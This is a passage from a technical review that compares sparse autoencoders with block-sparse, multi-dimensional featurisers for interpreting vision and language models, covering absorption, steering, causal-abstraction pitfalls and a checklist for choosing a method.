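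That comparison is unfair to the SAE if it doesn't need 32 latents. An SAE that tiles a curved feature may use only one latent at each point. Naming eight of 4,000 latents takes 80 bits, and if each coordinate takes 2 bits, the eight strengths bring the SAE's total to 96. The blocks need 64 bits for the names and 64 for the 32 coordinates, or 128 in total. They give a shorter description only if their residual takes more than 32 fewer bits to encode. This is quite possible, since reducing the residual variance by 20% in each of 768 directions would save about 124 bits.

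The formula also assumes that all sets of latents are equally likely. If an SAE's latents always fire in the same groups of four, a better code could name each group once and reduce the code length back to 64 bits. The advantage of the blocks in that case is that the groups are identified during training, whereas with an SAE the researcher has to find them.

Fel and colleagues' main comparison instead fixes the number of blocks and the number active, then varies the block size, with size one standing for an SAE. Specifying which blocks are active then takes the same number of bits at every size, so any gain from blocks must come from a smaller residual. But the SAE also has fewer directions, which matters because the advantage of blocks in reconstruction shrank as the dictionary grew. Their sweep includes settings that would match both the total number of directions and the number active,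 such as 4,096 blocks of size four with 16 active and 16,384 single latents with 64 active.

### How large are the features in DINOv3?

With an allowed error of 20%, the Grassmannian design gave its shortest descriptions at block sizes between 2 and 4, and the best size fell as the number of blocks rose. For the vanilla design, the best size was 1, 2 or 3 depending on the setting, so separate directions were sometimes as good as any block. The Group Lasso worked with the largest blocks but left a residual that took more bits to describe. Fel and colleagues warn that these minima are shallow and come from a coarse grid of sizes, so they trust the general result that moderate blocks shorten the description, but not any particular size.

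Fel and colleagues also measured how much of each block the features use. The *stable rank* is the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance in the strongest direction. It is 1 if the block uses a single direction, 2 for a circle, and 2.5 if four directions have variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1. In DINOv3 the average stable rank levelled off near 3, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. They conclude that the model's features are about three-dimensional on average.

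The stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions, so three is better read as a low estimate. Another of their measures, the effective rank, depends on how evenly the variance is spread, and it was about 10 for vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of size 16. If the weak directions hold noise or fragments of other features, three is closer to the truth. But if they separate neighbouring values, as the extra twists in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count do, a three-dimensional block would discard useful information.

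### The curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, can serve as a test because earlier work had already found neurons in its early layers that detect curves, each responding to a limited range of orientations. SAE latents fill some of the gaps between these neurons, but each latent also covers only a limited range. When Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featuriser with blocks of size 16, a single block stayed active for all orientations and reconstructed the whole family of curve detectors.

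They then rotated an artificial curve through 360° and split the block's response into waves. The wave with one cycle per turn accounted for 59% of the variance, the two-cycle wave for 18%, and the three-cycle wave for 12%. The two-cycle wave has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180°, which would explain why some of the known neurons respond equally to both. The block also shows how the stable rank can understate the number of dimensions in a feature. If each wave traces a circle, the strongest direction has half of 59%, or 29.5%, of the variance, so the stable rank is 100/29.5 = 3.4, even though the three waves together occupy six dimensions.

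Because waves can describe any response on a circle, Fel and colleagues checked whether noise could have produced the two- and three-cycle waves. They gave the same block an input containing only the one-cycle wave and random noise of matching size. The two- and three-cycle waves then each accounted for just 0.04% of the variance, so those in the real response come from the network.

That control does not show that the network uses each wave separately. Neurons with narrow ranges would produce faster waves even if it didn't, just as narrow similarities between weekdays produced waves of two and three cycles per week. The block is a shorter description of the curve family than a list of neurons or latents, but showing what each wave contributes would require an experiment that removes them one at a time.

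### Detecting classes and steering images

On DINOv3, Fel and colleagues looked for the block that best detects each of 1,000 image classes. Blocks had higher F₁ scores than single latents at every level of sparsity, and the lead grew with block size. Part of this lead may come from the scoring, because they used labelled images to fit a direction inside each block. A single latent has no inner direction to fit, while larger blocks gave the classifier more parameters to adjust.

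Blocks also fired more evenly across neighbouring parts of an image. With 64 units active, the maps for blocks of size four were about five times smoother than those for single latents. We'd expect this if single latents tile a feature, since a different latent fires whenever the feature's value changes.

A search for lighting features found a clearer match with something outside the model. The researchers rendered 12 three-dimensional objects while moving an artificial sun, then looked for blocks that varied with the lighting on every object. One block tracked the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another tracked the amount of shadow. The first block's length followed the true brightness at every height of the sun. But length is a single number, so this is better evidence for a graded feature than for one that needs several dimensions.

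To test whether blocks can control a model's output, Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featuriser on SDXL, a text-to-image model. They prompted SDXL for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at a chosen value for four steps of generation. Different values gave different kinds of pretzel. For hats, men and cups of coffee, they fitted a flexible grid to the values each block normally takes and generated an image at each grid point. Neighbouring points gave similar images, although the grid's axes had no clear meaning.

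These images show that a block can contain usable variation within a concept. They don't show how much better a block is than several SAE latents adjusted together. Fel and colleagues also infer from their model of the geometry that steering inside a block keeps the images natural, but they don't measure whether it does.

### Tests on language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that their designs suit language poorly, so success on images doesn't show that richer featurisers are better for language models. Dalili and Mahdavi tested their subspace-aware SAEs (SASA) on GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. On GPT-2, they compared SASA, using blocks of six directions, with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Each method had 24,576 directions and a target of 120 active coordinates, and was trained on 300 million tokens.

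One of the main measures is *absorption*. A latent for "begins with S" may not activate on "snake" because a latent for snakes already includes that information, so someone relying on the first latent would miss the word. The mean absorption score measures how much of a feature's representation comes from other latents when its main latents don't fully represent it.

| Measure on GPT-2 | SASA | Best of the three SAEs |
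|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption of first letters (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Absorption of concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in naming the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Label score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The ten families include weekdays, months, colours and countries. "Prediction quality" compares the model's loss after reconstruction with its normal loss, on a scale where replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%. On this scale, SASA lost 1.3% of the model's performance, about four times as much as the best SAE did.

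The first-letter result is the fairest comparison of absorption because Dalili and Mahdavi scored individual coordinates for all methods, but it depends on the settings. With 60 active coordinates instead of 120, BatchTopK had slightly lower absorption than SASA (9.1% against 10.7%). With 120 active coordinates and twice as many directions, TopK also had lower absorption than SASA (13.2% against 16.6%).

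SASA's lead on concept families was more consistent, but there the researchers scored a whole block as one unit and each SAE latent separately. A block covering all seven weekdays is less likely to miss one than a single latent is. Reducing SASA's blocks from six directions to two raised family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best SAE's rate, so much of the advantage comes from the size of the unit. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since larger units are the purpose of the method, but an SAE with latents grouped after training would be a useful additional baseline.

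The member-prediction test measures whether the units that detect a family also reveal which member is present. A classifier received either one six-dimensional block or up to six SAE latents. To be eligible, a unit had to fire on at least half of the family's examples. This rule excludes a latent that fires only on "Tuesday", even though it would identify Tuesday perfectly, so the test favours blocks over an SAE with a separate latent for each day. When the classifier could use 24 directions, SASA scored 94.8% and BatchTopK 86.7%, which narrowed the gap from 17 points to 8.

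SASA and the SAEs were also trained differently. SASA normalised its inputs and raised its learning rate gradually at the start, whereas the SAEs did neither. The comparison therefore changes more than the unit of description, and it isn't clear how much the training differences matter.

On Mistral 7B, SASA had a mean first-letter absorption of 25.9%, compared with 66.1% for a published ReLU SAE that had twice as many directions and twice as much training data. SASA also preserved the model's predictions slightly better. But the SAE had about 285 active latents per token, while SASA had 80 active coordinates. In the GPT-2 experiments, absorption usually rose with the number of active latents, so part of the difference may be due to the SAE's higher number rather than to SASA's use of blocks.

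Dalili and Mahdavi also steered Mistral at layer 8 with prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Removing everything in the weekday block from the earlier "Monday" cut the probability that the next word would be a weekday from 90.0% to 45.2%. In prompts where a weekday was unlikely, adding a vector from the block at twice its normal scale raised the probability from 5.0% to 80.1%. Random vectors had almost no effect. The block therefore affects the output, but about half of the original probability remained without it, so the model also had the information elsewhere.

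*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares block-sparse and single-direction featurisers on models that control robots, and reports that blocks capture the geometry better. The features it found include the state of the task and the robot's progress on it. Such quantities vary continuously, as do the opening of a gripper and the position of an arm, so robots are a natural application for blocks. Results on robots are weaker evidence about whether most features in text need blocks.

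### What blocks cost

A block's axes are arbitrary, so a researcher who finds a useful block still has to work out what its coordinates mean. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that they often do this by manual inspection. PCA's axes may not match hue, brightness or any other familiar quantity.

Blocks are also harder to label. SASA's label score was about three to five points lower than those of the SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that it may be hard for one description to cover several related values. The score also reflects only when a block fires, not where in the block the activation lies. A label such as "calendar terms" could score well on the block that responds to days, months, years and seasons without identifying which part of the block means "winter". A fuller test would have the language model predict both when the block fires and the activation's position within it.

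Choosing a block size, selection rule and encoder adds work and makes comparisons less certain. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) studies only the Grassmannian version, in which the encoder and decoder share weights.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, show that the encoder affects which directions a featuriser learns. They measure the interference between two features as

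overlap of directions × how often both fire × average product of their strengths

If two features have directions that overlap by 0.6 and fire together on one input in 100,000, and the product of their activations averages 4 when they do, their interference is 0.000024. With the same average product, an overlap of only 0.05 gives an interference of 0.02 if the features fire together on a tenth of inputs, more than 800 times as much. In SAEs trained on a small language model, sharing weights between the encoder and decoder pushed features that fire together towards perpendicular directions. Adding a bias or giving the encoder its own weights allowed them to overlap more. Comparing a block featuriser that has shared weights to an SAE that has separate ones therefore tests the combined effect of the blocks and the weight sharing.

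### When a flexible method can fit anything

The tests described so far compare descriptions of activations. Researchers also want to know whether a feature plays the role they assign to it in the model's computation, and a more flexible method makes a false confirmation more likely.

*Causal abstraction* is a formal way to test such a claim. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables, then uses an *alignment map* to translate activations into coordinates that include those variables. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, replaces one variable's value in the first run with its value from the second, translates the result back into an activation and lets the model finish its run. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the fraction of these tests in which the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

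Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without limits on the map, this test can fit almost any algorithm to any network. Their theorem needs fairly weak conditions, mainly that different inputs give different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output. The map itself can then recognise the input, calculate the variable and choose an activation that leads to the desired answer.

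A tiny network shows how this happens. Its middle layer stores two bits, and its later layers output 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose we claim that the middle layer has already worked out whether the bits differ. An unrestricted map can relabel the four stored states as follows:

| Stored bits | "Do they differ?" | First bit |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
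| 11 | 0 | 1 |

If we start from 00 and change the answer to 1 while keeping the first bit, the map gives 01, and the network correctly outputs 1. Every such test succeeds, even though the middle layer only copies its input, because the map does the comparison. A map that could only rotate the activations would fail here. For example, if it swapped the first bit, giving 01 the first bit of 10 would produce 11, and the network would output 0 even though the bits differ in both original inputs.

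The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy when they aligned randomly initialised language models with an algorithm for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, a task that untrained models can't do. They could also align the algorithm with the smallest models in the Pythia family, which had been trained but couldn't solve the task. In a separate experiment, small networks seemed to match an algorithm best in their first layer, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers used more powerful maps.

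A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, but an unrestricted map can find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Requiring linear maps avoids their theorem, and may exclude fewer features than it seems to. A circle or a character-count curve is nonlinear, but it lies in a flat subspace that a linear map can isolate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that researchers at the time knew of multi-dimensional linear representations of causal variables in pretrained language models, but no nonlinear ones. Block featurisers mostly satisfy the linearity requirement, because replacing the coordinates of a chosen block is a linear edit. Block size still matters, since replacing a subspace as large as the whole activation would transfer any answer.

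Linear maps can also mislead. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), they can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher hopes to find, and more flexible linear maps increase the risk. In one task, the subject's gender appeared to control whether a verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even perfect agreement between a model and an algorithm under interventions doesn't show where the model represents each variable. That requires a separate part of the activation for each variable.

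Testing on new inputs is a weaker safeguard than usual, because a flexible map can learn the algorithm and apply it correctly to inputs it has never seen, as the two-bit map would. A better control is to fit the same kind of map to the same architecture with random weights. If that also succeeds, the result is little evidence of what the model learned in training. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach perfect accuracy. It may therefore be more informative to compare how simple a working map can be in trained and untrained models than to ask whether any map works.

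### Are simple directions still enough?

Detecting one value of a multi-dimensional feature usually takes only one direction. If the seven weekdays lie on a regular heptagon of radius 1, the dot product with Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 detects only Tuesday. A single direction in this plane can also detect any run of neighbouring days, but not "Monday or Thursday".

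Fel and colleagues compared probes trained on featuriser codes with linear probes trained directly on DINOv3's activations. The probes on codes were better at classifying images and nearly matched the probes on activations at segmentation and depth. These results are consistent with how a featuriser reconstructs activations. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the featuriser's coordinates, so any linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on the codes. The codes can do better than the activations only through the nonlinear step that selects which blocks are active, and they lose whatever the reconstruction leaves out.

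A linear probe can easily read even a strongly curved feature, such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A linear probe is therefore the natural first choice for a known property with labelled examples. A block is more useful when the researcher doesn't know which property to look for, or wants to see how a property's values relate to one another.

Steering towards a single target may not need a block either. In the Mistral experiment, adding one fixed vector made weekdays and months likely. That vector came from a block, but the experiment compared it only with other blocks and random vectors. Without comparisons to the best SAE latent or to the difference between average activations with and without a weekday, the experiment doesn't show that finding the block first was worthwhile.

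The case for blocks and curves is stronger when the aim is to move between values without disturbing anything else. In Llama 3.2 1B, moving along a curve shifted the mean more cleanly than moving along a straight line, but combining several linear probes also worked over part of the range. A curve should therefore be compared with a few directions chosen for neighbouring values, because a single straight line across the whole range is much easier to beat.

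### A checklist for choosing

1. **Decide what the featuriser is for.** To detect a known property or push the output towards one target, start with a linear probe or a difference between averages. Keep the direction unless a richer method does clearly better on new examples.
2. **Test the strengths.** Replace each latent's strength with a fixed value when it fires. If neither the model's loss nor the task suffers, and strength predicts no named quantity, an on/off code is enough. If they do suffer, keep a continuous direction before trying a block.
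3. **Look for values that need several coordinates.** A block is worth trying if the values vary together in a way that no choice of axes separates, and if editing the subspace changes the output in the expected order.
4. **Give the alternatives the same resources.** Match the number of directions, active coordinates, training tokens, input normalisation and encoder design. Let the SAE use any latents that help, including those for a single value, and include a version with latents grouped after training.
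5. **Set the required accuracy first.** Choose it from the task, check that the feature of interest survives reconstruction, and only then compare description lengths. Try several block sizes and prefer the smallest that performs about as well as the rest.
6. **Try to make the method succeed where it shouldn't.** Repeat the test with random weights, shuffled values and random subspaces of the same size. Use edits no larger than the model's normal variation.
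7. **Label both presence and position.** Someone else should be able to use the description of a block to predict when it fires and which value it holds. If they can predict only when it fires, a single direction may serve just as well.
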